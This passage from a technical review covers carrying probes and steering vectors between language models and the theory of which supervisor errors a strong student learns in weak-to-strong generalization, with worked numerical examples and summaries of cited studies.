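| Gemma → Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

Probes kept 81 to 91 per cent, and steering kept less than probing in 11 of the 12 cases. Sadeghi and Becker had decided in advance to count 80 per cent or more as strong sharing and less than 50 per cent as weak. Nine cases were inconclusive because steering kept between 50 and 80 per cent. The 12 cases also come from only three models, so any peculiarity of Gemma would affect eight of them.

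The gap is probably smaller than the table suggests, because AUROC flattens out near 1. If the target's own probe has an AUROC of 0.97, a carried probe with two thirds of the separation between the classes still scores about 0.90, which is 84 per cent of the above-chance performance. Measured by separation, the carried probes kept 65 to 79 per cent and beat steering in nine cases instead of 11. All six truthfulness cases and all six "unknown" cases held up. In the "unknown" cases, carried probes kept 82 to 92 per cent of the separation, while carried steering directions achieved 30 to 79 per cent of the target's own gain in abstentions.

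Errors in the maps may also account for some of the loss in steering. The maps explained 48 to 70 per cent of the variance in new neutral text but only 13 to 47 per cent in the texts about truthfulness and sentiment.

Directions transferred poorly under the wrong rule. Probes mapped forward into Gemma kept between −10 and 17 per cent of above-chance performance. Gemma's mean-difference direction had almost no steering effect in the other models when transferred with the probe rule. With the steering rule, it had 62 to 81 per cent of the effect of the target model's own direction.

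A carried direction can also work without resembling the target's own, so cosine similarity is a poor test of whether a transfer has worked. The two sentiment directions carried into Gemma had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's mean difference, yet they steered Gemma 72 and 70 per cent as strongly as it did. Gemma's mean difference barely separates positive from negative reviews, so much of its length probably has little to do with sentiment.

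### A better-fitting map can carry a probe worse

Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, tested probes on 30 ordered pairs drawn from six models. They restricted the map between models to an orthogonal Procrustes map, essentially the best-fitting rotation, and fitted it on 600 neutral sentences. Transferred mean-difference probes kept about 94 to 99.5 per cent of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own mean-difference probe on harmful requests, human preferences between responses, and the difficulty of maths problems. On TruthfulQA they kept 86 per cent, or 74 per cent when measured against the target's better-performing logistic probe.

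Ridge regression and neural networks predicted the target model's activations more accurately than the rotation did, but probes transferred less well through them. The transferred probes had a median AUROC over four tasks of 0.81 to 0.85, compared with 0.88 for the rotation. More text didn't reverse the ranking, even at 20,000 sentences.

Alpman and Altun's explanation is that ridge regression shrinks directions that vary little in neutral text, because errors in them add little to its loss. A probe may depend on those directions. The top quarter of directions held about 97 per cent of the neutral text's variance, but 40 per cent of the maths probe's squared length lay outside them. A rotation preserves lengths, so it doesn't shrink any direction. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, a rotation matched ridge regression in ten cases and did worse in the two sentiment cases that mapped into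 Gemma, so it is a good default but not always the best map.

Correcting for covariance usually improves detection within one model, but mean-difference probes transferred best between models in Alpman and Altun's four main tasks. On harmful requests, they reached an AUROC of 0.97 after transfer, compared with 0.91 for logistic regression. The covariance correction relies on low-variance directions, which are hard to estimate and match poorly between models. Mean-difference probes are therefore usually the better choice for transfer, unless they already work badly in the source model. Gemma's mean differences for truthfulness and sentiment had AUROCs of only 0.52 to 0.58 when transferred to the other two models Sadeghi and Becker tested.

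Alpman and Altun didn't pursue steering, because preliminary attempts to write rotated activations back into a model had failed their criteria.

### Some concepts belong to one model

Whether a model will give in to a user's false claim depends on the model, unlike whether a prompt is harmful. In Alpman and Altun's sycophancy test, AUROC fell from 0.82 for the target model's own logistic probe to 0.62 for one carried over from another model. For mean-difference probes, it fell from 0.78 to 0.71. The models often gave in on different prompts, so even a perfect copy of the source model's probe would have made mistakes. For the mean-difference probes, this disagreement explained 31 per cent of the drop over all prompts, and 98 per cent on prompts where the user's suggestion went against the model's own answer.

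*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports a similar failure for probes that predict which steps in a chain of reasoning matter. The probes were 77 to 81 per cent accurate on activations from the model they were trained on, but only 50 to 69 per cent accurate on aligned activations from another model.

Bakker and Louizos describe each text by the angles between its activation and those of several hundred fixed "anchor" texts, which avoids fitting a map between models. Every model then has one coordinate per anchor, whatever its width. After using other models to choose the most reliable source, they kept 85 to 99 per cent of above-chance AUROC, depending on the type of task. But a transferred probe for whether a maths solution would be correct scored 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B. A probe trained on that model reached 0.79, so the information was present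 in its activations. In Alpman and Altun's comparison, rotation beat the anchor method by 0.11 to 0.19 AUROC.

### Reusing a probe after further training

A map may be unnecessary when one model is a further-trained version of the other, because the further training starts from the same coordinates. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained logistic probes to detect harmful requests on four base models. Tsatsos then applied the probes unchanged to two successors of each base model: the developer's chat model and a "distilled" model, which DeepSeek had trained on reasoning written by its stronger R1 model.

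Each probe's input was the average of the last eight tokens. The 450 prompts came from XSTest, which uses alarming words in both harmful and harmless requests, such as killing a person and killing a Python process. Tsatsos tested each probe on types of prompt left out of its training data. The angles measure how far the mean difference had rotated.

| Base model | AUROC on base | On distilled model | Rotation | On chat model | Rotation |
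|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 34.9° | 0.872 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 35.1° | 0.925 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 31.2° | 0.926 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 30.5° | 0.938 | 17.1° |

AUROC hardly changed, and on a separate set of prompts it changed by only −0.015 to +0.053. If each class were spread equally in all directions and rotation were the only problem, a probe would keep a share $\cos\theta$ of the successor's class separation, or about 82 to 86 per cent for the distilled models. The probes kept 88 to 98 per cent, probably because part of the rotation was at right angles to the probe, where it can't affect the score. Under distillation, directions for 38 unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by similar amounts, so the rotation wasn't specific to harmfulness.

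The AUROC was stable, but at the default threshold the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless but alarming requests in the base models and 38 to 68 per cent in the distilled ones. Anyone who reuses a probe therefore needs to set its threshold again.

Steering vectors can also still work after a model is trained further. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) took vectors that improve mathematical reasoning and swapped them between base, chat and maths versions of the same model, and most swaps still helped.

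Leask and Al Moubayed, in work from the MATS research programme, offer a way to describe a probe without reference to coordinates. They rewrite its direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten activations, without losing task performance:

$$w = \sum_{i=1}^{10} c_i\, h(x_i) .$$

The mean difference is already a weighted sum of activations on a set of texts, with equal positive weights on one class and equal negative weights on the other. A researcher can run the same texts through another model and apply the same weights to its activations. Leask and Al Moubayed report that their probes are invariant to affine changes of the activation space, and that such changes partly explain why some probes fail after fine-tuning. They also report that the representation itself had changed less than other methods suggested.

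Using the same recipe in both models doesn't guarantee that the scores are preserved. If the weights sum to zero, repeating the sum in B gives $M_{A\to B}\,w$, which is the steering rule. A dot product with that vector preserves the scores only if the map is a rotation. If the map also stretches the space, the score needs a correction, such as using $w^\top \Sigma^{-1} h$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations in each model.

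### Carrying a concept from a weak model to a strong one

These methods suggest that, instead of training a strong model on a weak model's labels, one could find the concept's direction in the weak model and transfer it to the strong model. Three studies have tried something like this with models of different sizes.

- Chen and colleagues carried probes from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M, where they were about as accurate as the larger model's own. Between Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights, carried steering vectors changed the language of the response well for some languages and poorly for others.
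- *VERS* (2026) carried a steering direction from Qwen3-1.7B to larger Qwen3 models. It shortened their reasoning and reduced expressions of doubt at every size tested, up to 235 billion weights, with the strength tuned separately for each model.
- Bakker and Louizos carried a probe from a Llama model with 1 billion weights to one with 70 billion, on multiple-choice questions. It scored 0.948, close to the 0.960 of the large model's own probe, although a probe trained and tested on the small model reached only 0.682.

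The carried probe may succeed on Llama by detecting which option the model is about to choose, since it reads the activation just before the model answers. A 70-billion-weight model usually chooses correctly, so this could make the result look like an ideal case of weak-to-strong transfer. Bakker and Louizos found that transfer worked better into models that answered more accurately, which fits this explanation. Comparing the probe's predictions with the large model's own answers would help test it.

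The weak model's mistakes can carry over even without training on its labels. The probe rule estimates the weak model's activation from the strong model's and then applies the weak probe. If that estimate were perfect, the carried probe would reproduce all the weak probe's scores, including the wrong ones. It can do better only if the map loses whatever caused the errors. Random noise in the weak model's activations would disappear because nothing in the strong model predicts it, but a tendency to score long answers as true could survive because the strong model also represents length.

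The smaller model's width also limits which directions can transfer. A linear map from a 2,000-dimensional residual stream can reach at most 2,000 independent directions in the larger model, so it can't fully reproduce a steering vector that lies partly outside their span.

If labelled texts are available, it is usually better to run the strong model on them and train a new probe than to carry one over from another model. Alpman and Altun found that a carried probe was worth about 4 to 57 labelled examples, depending on the task. Carrying one makes most sense when the original texts are private or lost. For weak-to-strong training, it would be more useful to compare a carried probe with a strong model trained on the weak model's labels, but neither Chen and colleagues nor Bakker and Louizos did this. Both also trained their source probes on the data sets' own labels, so their experiments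 don't show what happens when the weak model's concept is wrong.

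## Which of a weak supervisor's errors does a strong model learn?

A strong student can outperform its weak supervisor only if it fails to learn some of the mistakes in the labels. When both models are linear heads on fixed representations, we can work out which mistakes the student won't learn. Most of this theory concerns regression, where labels are numbers and error is the average squared difference between a model's predictions and the truth.

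### Errors the student cannot express

Each function of the input can be treated as a point in space, with the squared distance between two points equal to the average squared difference between the functions. The functions that a linear head can produce from $h_s$ form a subspace. With unlimited weak labels, the student learns the function in this subspace closest to the supervisor. It therefore keeps the part of the supervisor's error that lies within the subspace and loses the part perpendicular to it.

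Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this picture into a theorem. They define the misfit as the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's, and prove that

$$\text{student error} \;\le\; \text{supervisor error} - \text{misfit}.$$

The proof uses a version of Pythagoras' theorem. The supervisor, the student and the truth form a triangle with an angle of at least 90 degrees at the student. If the supervisor's error is 5 and the misfit is 4, the student's error is at most 1, and exactly 1 for linear heads.

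The theorem makes no assumption about how the supervisor works, but it makes four about the student:

- The set of possible heads is convex, so any weighted average of two heads is also allowed. Linear heads satisfy this.
- Some head on $h_s$ reproduces the truth exactly.
- The student finds the best fit to the weak labels over the whole population.
- The loss is squared error.

A second theorem relaxes the assumptions that the strong model can represent the truth exactly and that data is unlimited, but it adds error terms that can be large. One shrinks with the fourth root of the number of weak labels, so making it ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many labels. In Charikar and colleagues' experiments on synthetic and real data, the gain still closely matched the misfit.

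The assumption that the student can express the truth matters a great deal. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give the exact result without it. Let $A$ be the error that the student would have with perfect labels. Then

$$\text{student error} = A + \lVert e_{\text{in}} \rVert^2, \qquad \text{gain over supervisor} = \lVert e_{\text{out}} \rVert^2 - A ,$$

where $e_{\text{in}}$ is the part of the supervisor's error that the student can express and $e_{\text{out}}$ is the rest.

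One of their examples shows how misleading the misfit can be when $A$ is not zero. Let $u$, $z$ and $v$ be independent coin tosses, each worth +1 or −1, and suppose the student can express $u$ and $z$ but not $v$. The supervisor predicts $2u + z + v$, so the student learns $2u + z$ and the misfit is 1.

- If the truth is $\tfrac{1}{2}u + v$, the supervisor's error is 3.25 and the student's is 4.25.
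- If the truth is $-\tfrac{1}{2}u - v$, the supervisor's error is 11.25 and the student's is 8.25.

The student is worse than its supervisor in one case and better in the other, but the inputs, the weak labels and the misfit are identical in both, so no amount of unlabelled data is enough to distinguish them.

### Adding the supervisor's representation

Charikar and colleagues take the supervisor's error as given, while Xue and colleagues derive it from the weak model's representation, $h_w$, so they can predict what kind of mistake the supervisor will make.

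Their theory relies on the principal representation, the part of a model's representation whose sample statistics match the population's. In the remaining, non-principal part, each training input either is similar to no other input or has very small values. A head can use this part to memorise training labels, but what it memorises has almost no effect on its predictions for new inputs.

Suppose that the supervisor labels $N$ inputs for the student. For each model, let $K$ be the $N \times N$ kernel of inner products between the principal representations of these inputs. Xue and colleagues define

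$$P = \tfrac{1}{N}K\left(\tfrac{1}{N}K + (\beta + \gamma)I\right)^{-1},$$

where $\beta$ is the penalty on large weights and $\gamma$ is the strength with which each input resembles only itself in the non-principal part. $P_w$ is this matrix for the weak model and $P_s$ is the one for the strong model.

Each $P$ is a "scaled projection". It multiplies the size of a pattern of outputs over the $N$ inputs that has eigenvalue $\lambda$ in $K/N$ by $\lambda/(\lambda + \beta + \gamma)$. If $\beta + \gamma = 0.1$, a pattern with an eigenvalue of 0.9 keeps 90 per cent of its size, and one with an eigenvalue of 0.01 keeps 9 per cent. So how much of a pattern a model can express depends on regularisation as well as on the representation.

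Their main theorem concerns the prediction gap, which is the average squared difference between the predictions of the student and the strong ceiling on new inputs. With high probability,

$$\text{PredGap} = \left\lVert P_s\,(I - P_w)\,\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\,y \right\rVert^2 \pm o(1),$$

where $o(1)$ stands for an amount that vanishes as the samples grow. The factors are easiest to read from right to left:

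- $y/\sqrt{N}$ is the list of true labels, scaled so that its squared length is the average squared label.
- $I - P_w$ removes what the supervisor can learn through its principal representation, leaving the supervisor's errors.
- $P_s$ keeps the part of those errors that the student can learn through its own principal representation.

If the ceiling is nearly perfect, the prediction gap is nearly equal to the student's error. With weak regularisation and well-behaved representations, the student's error is approximately the gap plus the ceiling's error. In general, the square root of the student's error is only guaranteed to be at most the sum of the square roots of the gap and the ceiling's error. For example, with a gap of 0.09 and a ceiling error of 0.04, the student's error would be about 0.13 in the well-behaved case and at most 0.25 in general.

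Both matrices describe the same $N$ inputs, so the formula works for models of different widths and needs no map between their coordinates.

### A worked example: 0.4 becomes 0.16

Xue and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a label $y$ that has mean 0 and variance 1. The strong representation contains $y$ itself as one coordinate. The weak one contains only a noisy version,

$$q = \sqrt{\eta}\; y + \sqrt{1-\eta}\;\zeta ,$$

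where $\zeta$ is independent noise with variance 1, and $\eta$ is the strength of the signal. Both representations also have a huge number of faint, random coordinates, which make up their non-principal parts.

Take $\eta = 0.6$. The supervisor's best prediction is $\sqrt{0.6}\,q$, or about $0.6y + 0.49\zeta$. Its error is therefore

$$y - (0.6y + 0.49\zeta) = 0.4y - 0.49\zeta ,$$

and the average square of this is $0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40$.

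The student's only principal coordinate is $y$, so it can express multiples of $y$ but nothing that depends on $\zeta$. On new inputs it predicts $0.6y$. The two parts of the supervisor's error meet different fates:

| Part of the supervisor's error | Average square | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| $0.4y$: predictions are too close to zero | 0.16 | The student copies it |
| $-0.49\zeta$: noise in the weak representation | 0.24 | The student filters it out |

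The student's error is 0.16 and the ceiling's is approximately 0, so the student recovers $0.24/0.40 = 60$ per cent of the gap. For other values of the signal strength $\eta$, the supervisor's error is $1-\eta$, the student's is $(1-\eta)^2$, and the share recovered is $\eta$.

The copied error in this example is mild. Predicting $0.6y$ instead of $y$ does not change the ranking of the inputs, so a student that only had to say whether $y$ is positive would always be right, while the supervisor would be right about 78 per cent of the time. For yes-or-no tasks, errors that point in some other direction the student can express are more worrying.

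### Fitting wrong labels without harm

This student shows what statisticians call benign overfitting. It reproduces the weak labels almost perfectly on its training inputs, including the $\zeta$ part that it can't express through its principal representation, but its predictions on new inputs don't contain that part.

The faint random coordinates make it possible. Suppose there are 1,000 training inputs and ten million such coordinates. The random parts of any two inputs are then almost perpendicular. The head can correct its prediction for one training input by adding a multiple of that input's random part to its weights, which hardly affects its predictions for the others. A new input has a random part of its own, almost perpendicular to all 1,000 stored ones. The leftover corrections add only about

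$$0.24 \times \frac{1{,}000}{10{,}000{,}000} = 0.000024$$

to the average squared error. The total variance of the random coordinates also has to be small compared with the number of training inputs, because otherwise they would absorb some of the signal as well.

High agreement with the weak labels during training therefore doesn't prove that a student has copied its supervisor's errors. Agreement on new inputs is more informative. In the example, the misfit on new inputs is 0.24, and Charikar and colleagues' formula correctly gives a student error of $0.40 - 0.24 = 0.16$.

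*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) proves a more extreme result for yes-or-no labels. The supervisor is barely more accurate than random guessing. The student's features include all of the supervisor's, so it could imitate the supervisor exactly. Both models fit their training labels perfectly, with the smallest weights that do so. As the problem grows, the student's accuracy approaches 100 per cent if it has enough weak labels, and 50 per cent if it has too few.

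Their proof writes the student's score as the true signal times a number $\lambda$, plus independent noise with variance 1. The student's accuracy is then

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan(\lambda),$$

which is 51.6 per cent for $\lambda = 0.05$ and 96.8 per cent for $\lambda = 10$. The supervisor's labels contain a weak trace of the true direction, mixed with small amounts of a great many others. The strong features vary more along the true direction than the weak features do. This lets the student pick up the trace while the errors stay spread thinly over the other directions.

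So a student can avoid learning errors that it can fully express, if its features vary little in the directions of those errors. This agrees with the scaled projections in Xue and colleagues' formula and corrects the simplest geometric picture.

The jump from 50 to 100 per cent requires the true label to line up with one of the directions of greatest variance, which Wu and Sahai say rarely happens in practice. They also expect the student to imitate its supervisor once weak labels far outnumber features. If the student's features have the same pattern of variances as the supervisor's, the student succeeds only where the supervisor would have succeeded too.

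### Label noise, and why different features can help

A supervisor also makes mistakes because its own training labels were noisy. Xue and colleagues largely exclude these mistakes by assuming enough data for noise in the principal part to average out. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies the opposite case, in which both models can represent the task well and noise causes most of the error.

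Their analysis depends on intrinsic dimension, the number of directions along which a model's features vary. (On real data they count the directions needed to capture 99 per cent of the variance.) Let $d_w$ and $d_s$ be the intrinsic dimensions of the weak and strong features, and let $d_\cap$ measure how much the two sets of directions overlap. If the supervisor trained on $n$ examples with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the errors due to noise are

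$$\text{supervisor: } \frac{\sigma^2}{n - d_w - 1}\, d_w , \qquad \text{student: } \frac{\sigma^2}{n - d_w - 1}\left(d_\cap + \frac{d_s}{N}(d_w - d_\cap)\right).$$

The student inherits all the noise in the shared directions, however many weak labels it gets. In directions that only the supervisor has, the noise shrinks by a factor of $d_s/N$.

Dong and colleagues explain this with the task of recognising a car's brand. If the supervisor uses the car's shape and the student uses its logo, the supervisor's mistakes about shapes are unrelated to the logo. They then act like random label errors in the student's training and average out over many cars. If both models use the shape, the same mistake recurs whenever that shape does, and more labels don't help.

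In the simulations, $d_s$ is 100 and $d_w$ is 200. With 10,000 weak labels, the formula puts the student's noise error at 6 per cent of the supervisor's if the overlap is 10, and 46 per cent if it is 90. The simulated student beat its supervisor in both cases. It could also beat the strong model trained directly on the supervisor's $n$ true labels, but only with the smaller overlap. When the label noise was very small, the student sometimes failed to beat even the supervisor.

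This result and Xue and colleagues' formula seem to conflict because they concern different errors. In the formula, overlap is good, and the gap is zero if the supervisor can learn everything that the student can. The formula covers errors from what the supervisor can't represent, which get smaller as its features cover more of the student's. This result covers errors from noise that the supervisor has fitted, which are easier to filter out if the features differ. An ideal supervisor would represent the task well using features that the student lacks.

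Dong and colleagues also tested their theory on estimating age from photographs of faces, using one strong image model and five weaker ones. The student tended to recover a larger share of the gap when its intrinsic dimension was below the supervisor's and when the measured overlap was a smaller fraction of the supervisor's dimension. Adding noise to the training labels also increased the share of the gap recovered, as the theory predicts.

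The evidence about overlap is weaker than it looks, because the two models' features have different widths and the researchers matched them with a random rotation. Under a random rotation, the expected overlap is $d_s d_w$ divided by the larger width, regardless of what the features represent. The experiment supports the role of intrinsic dimension, but it hardly tests whether the two models use the same information. Comparing the models' kernels on the same photographs would have been a better test.

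### Can a student improve without a better representation?

In Xue and colleagues' theory, the student's predictions are approximately $P_s P_w\, y$. If the two models had the same representation and regularisation, a pattern that the supervisor learned at 90 per cent of its true size would reach the student at 81 per cent, so the student could only do worse than the supervisor.

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) shows that identical models can still produce a gain. Both models are linear regressions on the same $p$ features, and both fit their labels exactly with the smallest possible weights, without a penalty or early stopping. Only the number of weak labels, $N$, limits the student.

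With $p$ or more weak labels, the student reproduces the supervisor exactly. With fewer, its weights are the supervisor's weights projected onto the span of its $N$ training inputs. This projection discards some of the supervisor's signal and some of its error. Discarding a direction helps when the supervisor's error along it is larger than the signal. The projection tends to keep the directions in which the inputs vary most, so the student is more accurate than the supervisor if the supervisor's error lies mostly in other directions. If the inputs varied equally in all directions, the student would not improve on the supervisor.

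In one simulation with 400 features, the supervisor trained on 200 noisy examples. The student did worse than the supervisor when it had fewer than about 17 weak labels. With more labels it did better, until it became a copy of the supervisor. When the labels were noisier and variance fell more steeply from one direction to the next, the student did better than the supervisor with one or two weak labels, worse with 3 to 29, and better again with more.

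In a second model, the student has more random features than the supervisor. A larger student is necessary for improvement but doesn't guarantee it. In a setting with 400 input coordinates, of which 20 carry the signal, the supervisor has 16 features and the student has 320. Zeinalpour and Najafi's formulas predict that the student does better than the supervisor with about 45 to 143 weak labels, worse with about 143 to 648, and better again with more than that. Their simulations matched the predictions closely except near 320 labels, where the number of labels equals the number of student features and errors become very large.

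These results show that overlap between representations can't fully explain which of the supervisor's errors the student learns. The amount of data also determines which directions the student learns, and more weak labels can make the student worse.

### Filtering by stopping early

Stopping training early can filter out errors too. Under gradient descent, a student learns a pattern with kernel eigenvalue $\psi$ to a fraction $1 - e^{-\psi t}$ of its full size by time $t$. At $t = 5$, it has learned 99 per cent of a pattern with an eigenvalue of 1, but only 5 per cent of one with an eigenvalue of 0.01. If most of the supervisor's errors are in patterns with small eigenvalues, a student stopped at that point learns little of them.

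In *What Makes a Strong Model?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse this effect for stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights one example at a time. They bound the student's error by three terms: the mismatch between the two models' features, the noise passed on by the supervisor, and the error from the student's own training. Their analysis also covers a student identical to its supervisor, so it is consistent with Zeinalpour and Najafi's view that a better representation isn't always necessary.

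*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) examines how much early stopping can achieve with a narrow supervisor and an infinitely wide student, both with random features. If the true function has an average square of 1, the student's error is at least the square of the supervisor's error, no matter when training stops. For some simple true functions, a well-chosen stopping time brings the student's error down to the order of that square. If training never stops, the student ends up with the supervisor's error. The result relies on an approximation that Oliveira and Paquette support with simulations but have not proved for this type of network.

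The worked example from Xue and colleagues shows the same relationship, since $0.4^2 = 0.16$. The error of a best-fitting supervisor is uncorrelated with its predictions, so if its error is $L$, its predictions contain only a share $1 - L$ of the truth. A student that removes everything unrelated to the truth still falls short by $L$, which gives it a squared error of $L^2$.

The improvement reaches the square only in the best case. If the true function has several components that the student learns at different speeds, the stopping time that suits one may be wrong for another. Oliveira and Paquette give two examples in which the improvement falls short of the square for this reason.

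*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a student's error can fall at a faster rate than its supervisor's as the amount of data grows, but not if the supervisor is optimally tuned. If the supervisor isn't optimally tuned and noise causes most of its error, the student can always achieve a faster rate with a suitable penalty and number of features. In some cases the student reaches the best possible rate even though its supervisor's error doesn't shrink. The finding about optimally tuned supervisors is compatible with Oliveira and Paquette's result, because their supervisor has optimal weights but is limited to a narrow network.

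### How the choice of h changes the copied errors

Changing the representation changes $P_w$ and $P_s$, and therefore which errors the theory predicts the student will copy. In the worked example, suppose a researcher extracts a richer strong representation that contains both $y$ and $\zeta$, each with variance 1. The student can now express the supervisor's entire error, $0.4y - 0.49\zeta$, so its own error rises from 0.16 to 0.40 and it recovers none of the gap.

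A probe trained on plentiful true labels would be perfect on either representation, because it could ignore $\zeta$. So a high probe score doesn't show that a representation is suitable for weak-to-strong training.

Standardising the coordinates can also help a student learn a supervisor's mistake that depends on a low-variance coordinate. Suppose that the $\zeta$ coordinate has a variance of only 0.01 and that $\beta + \gamma = 0.1$. The student then learns 9 per cent of the $\zeta$ pattern, which adds about 0.002 to the prediction gap. Standardising raises the variance to 1, so the student learns 91 per cent of the pattern, which adds about 0.20.

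For the weak model, reading a layer with a clearer signal corresponds to a larger $\eta$. Raising $\eta$ from 0.6 to 0.8 reduces the supervisor's error from 0.40 to 0.20 and the student's from 0.16 to 0.04.

The best choice of supervisor also depends on the student's representation, so picking the most accurate supervisor can be a mistake. Li and Cai describe two situations in which the supervisors have the same average error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. A floor of $A = 2$ and error components of 1 and 4 would produce these numbers. A student that can express only the small component would have an error of $2 + 1 = 3$, and one that can express only the large component would have an error of $2 + 4 = 6$.

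A few true labels can help with this choice. For a fixed linear student with $k$ supervisors, Li and Cai show that the number of labels needed depends on at most $k - 1$ unknown directions, not on the width of the representation. With five supervisors, that is at most four directions, even if $h_s$ has 4,096 coordinates.

When a head is trained on frozen activations, the student learns from the extracted $h_s$, so a researcher can change the student by choosing another layer, pooling rule or scaling. When the whole strong model is fine-tuned, the extracted $h_s$ affects only the prediction of which errors the student will copy. The training run is the same whether the researcher analyses it with last-token activations, an activation map or tangent features, and at most one of these can give the right $P_s$. Tangent features have the strongest theoretical justification as long as fine-tuning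 stays close to linear. An activation map lacks that justification, so only experiments can show whether it identifies the errors that a fine-tuned student will copy.

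## Can representations predict weak-to-strong results before training?

Xue and colleagues turned their formula for the prediction gap into a metric for ranking supervisors that only requires running the pretrained models on unlabelled inputs. Comparing 28 candidate supervisors by fine-tuning the strong model on each one's labels would take 28 training runs.

### Removing the labels from the formula

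In the formula, the matrix $P_s(I-P_w)$ acts on the true labels. To remove the labels, Xue and colleagues replace the actual gap with its worst case. The operator norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector, so

$$\text{PredGap} \le C\,\lVert P_s(I-P_w)\rVert_{\text{op}}^2 + o(1),$$

where $C$ is the average squared label. On a given data set, $C$ is the same for every supervisor, so the norm alone ranks the bounds. A lower norm is better.

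They also derive a second metric, $\lVert P_s(I-P_w)P_s\rVert_{\text{op}}$, whose bound is tighter when the strong ceiling is nearly perfect. In their worked example, the supervisor's error was 0.40 and the student's was 0.16. The first norm is $\sqrt{0.4} \approx 0.63$, and squaring it gives a bound of 0.40. The second norm is 0.4, and squaring it gives 0.16, which matches the student's error. In experiments on real models, the two metrics did about equally well.

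The worst case can be far from the task at hand. Suppose the strong representation clearly encodes both the sentiment and the topic of a review, and the weak one encodes only the sentiment. The norm is then close to 1, because the strong model can learn topic labels and the weak model can't. This is accurate for topic classification. For sentiment classification, the true gap is close to zero, but the norm is still close to 1 because its calculation doesn't depend on the task.

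The metric also measures the student's distance to the ceiling, not its gain over the supervisor. If the student and supervisor have the same representation and regularisation, and each learns a share $p$ of some pattern, the matrix multiplies that pattern by $p(1-p)$, so the norm can't exceed 0.25. A norm that low is a good score, although in this theory such a student can't beat its supervisor.

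### Computing the metric

1. Run the pretrained weak and strong models on the $N$ unlabelled inputs that the supervisor would label. Extract a vector $h(x)$ for each input from each model.
2. In each model, discard the parts of the representation whose variance falls below a cut-off set by a constant $\alpha$.
3. For each model, compute the $N \times N$ kernel $K$ of inner products between the remaining vectors.
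4. For each model, compute $P = \tfrac{1}{N}K\left(\tfrac{1}{N}K + \beta_{\text{eff}} I\right)^{-1}$.
5. Find the largest singular value of $P_s(I-P_w)$, which is its operator norm.
6. Repeat this for every candidate supervisor and rank them from the lowest norm to the highest.

If the heads include a constant term, Xue and colleagues append a 1 to each vector. The calculation also uses three substitutes for quantities in the theory.

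| In the theory | In the calculation |
|---|---|
| A fixed representation $h$ | Last-layer embeddings if only a head is trained; activation maps of the pretrained model if the whole model is fine-tuned |
| The principal representation, which depends on the whole population | Principal components with at least $\alpha$ times the largest variance; for activation maps, single coordinates that pass the same test |
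| The weight penalty plus the regularising effect of the non-principal part, $\beta + \gamma$ | One constant, $\beta_{\text{eff}}$, chosen by tuning |

A linear head uses last-layer embeddings, so the first substitution matters only for full fine-tuning. Xue and colleagues describe the smaller language models' activation maps as having at most 8,000 dimensions. This suggests that they used one vector per layer rather than one per token, since Pythia-70M, with six layers of width 512, already produces 3,072 numbers for each token. Anyone who repeats the experiment therefore also has to choose a token or a pooling rule.

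The variance cut-off relies on the intuition that the principal part of a representation tends to have larger values. If the variances are 10, 2, 0.4 and 0.1, setting $\alpha = 0.05$ keeps two components and $\alpha = 0.02$ keeps three. The cut-off is riskier for single coordinates than for principal components, because the coordinates of the residual stream have no special status. One massive activation could also raise the cut-off so high that few other coordinates pass it.

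Xue and colleagues chose coordinates for activation maps to avoid a computationally heavy eigendecomposition of the covariance matrix. But PCA is possible from the kernel alone, because the $N \times N$ matrix $K/N$ has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the covariance matrix. Step 4 already inverts a matrix of this size, so for a few thousand inputs PCA would add little computation.

The constant $\beta_{\text{eff}}$ stands for everything that limits what a model learns, including the optimiser and early stopping. No formula gives its value for a real training run.

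### How tuning could flatter the result

All the weak models share one $\alpha$ and one $\beta_{\text{eff}}$, and the strong model has its own pair. Tuning can therefore adjust at most four constants, which limits how closely it can fit the results. Xue and colleagues used 0.1 for all four constants on every data set in the molecular experiment, and one setting for both data sets with the embedding models.

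For the language models, however, they tried two values of $\alpha$ and seven values of each $\beta_{\text{eff}}$, which makes 98 combinations per data set. They reported the combination that gave the strongest correlation with the students' actual errors. A researcher wouldn't know those errors before training, so although the metric itself can be computed without labels, tuning it this way requires both labels and finished training runs.

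Luck alone could produce a fairly high score under this procedure. With 28 supervisors and no real relationship, a rank correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.19, and the best of 98 independent attempts would average about 0.48. The 98 combinations are similar to one another, so the best of them would probably average less than that by luck. But even the worst combination gave a correlation of around 0.6 on all three data sets, which luck can't plausibly explain. That 0.6 is a safer guide than the best score to what an untuned metric would achieve.

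### The three experiments

In each experiment, Xue and colleagues trained the same strong model on labels from each weak model in turn and compared the student's error with the metric.

| | Molecules | Embedding models | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Three physical properties of molecules | Two sets of moral judgements | Science questions, Amazon reviews, reading comprehension |
| Strong model | MolBERT | NV-Embed-v2 | Qwen-7B |
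| Weak models | 150 small transformers | 22 embedding models | 28 language models |
| Part trained | Linear head | Linear head | Whole model |
| Student's error | Squared error | Share misclassified | Share misclassified |

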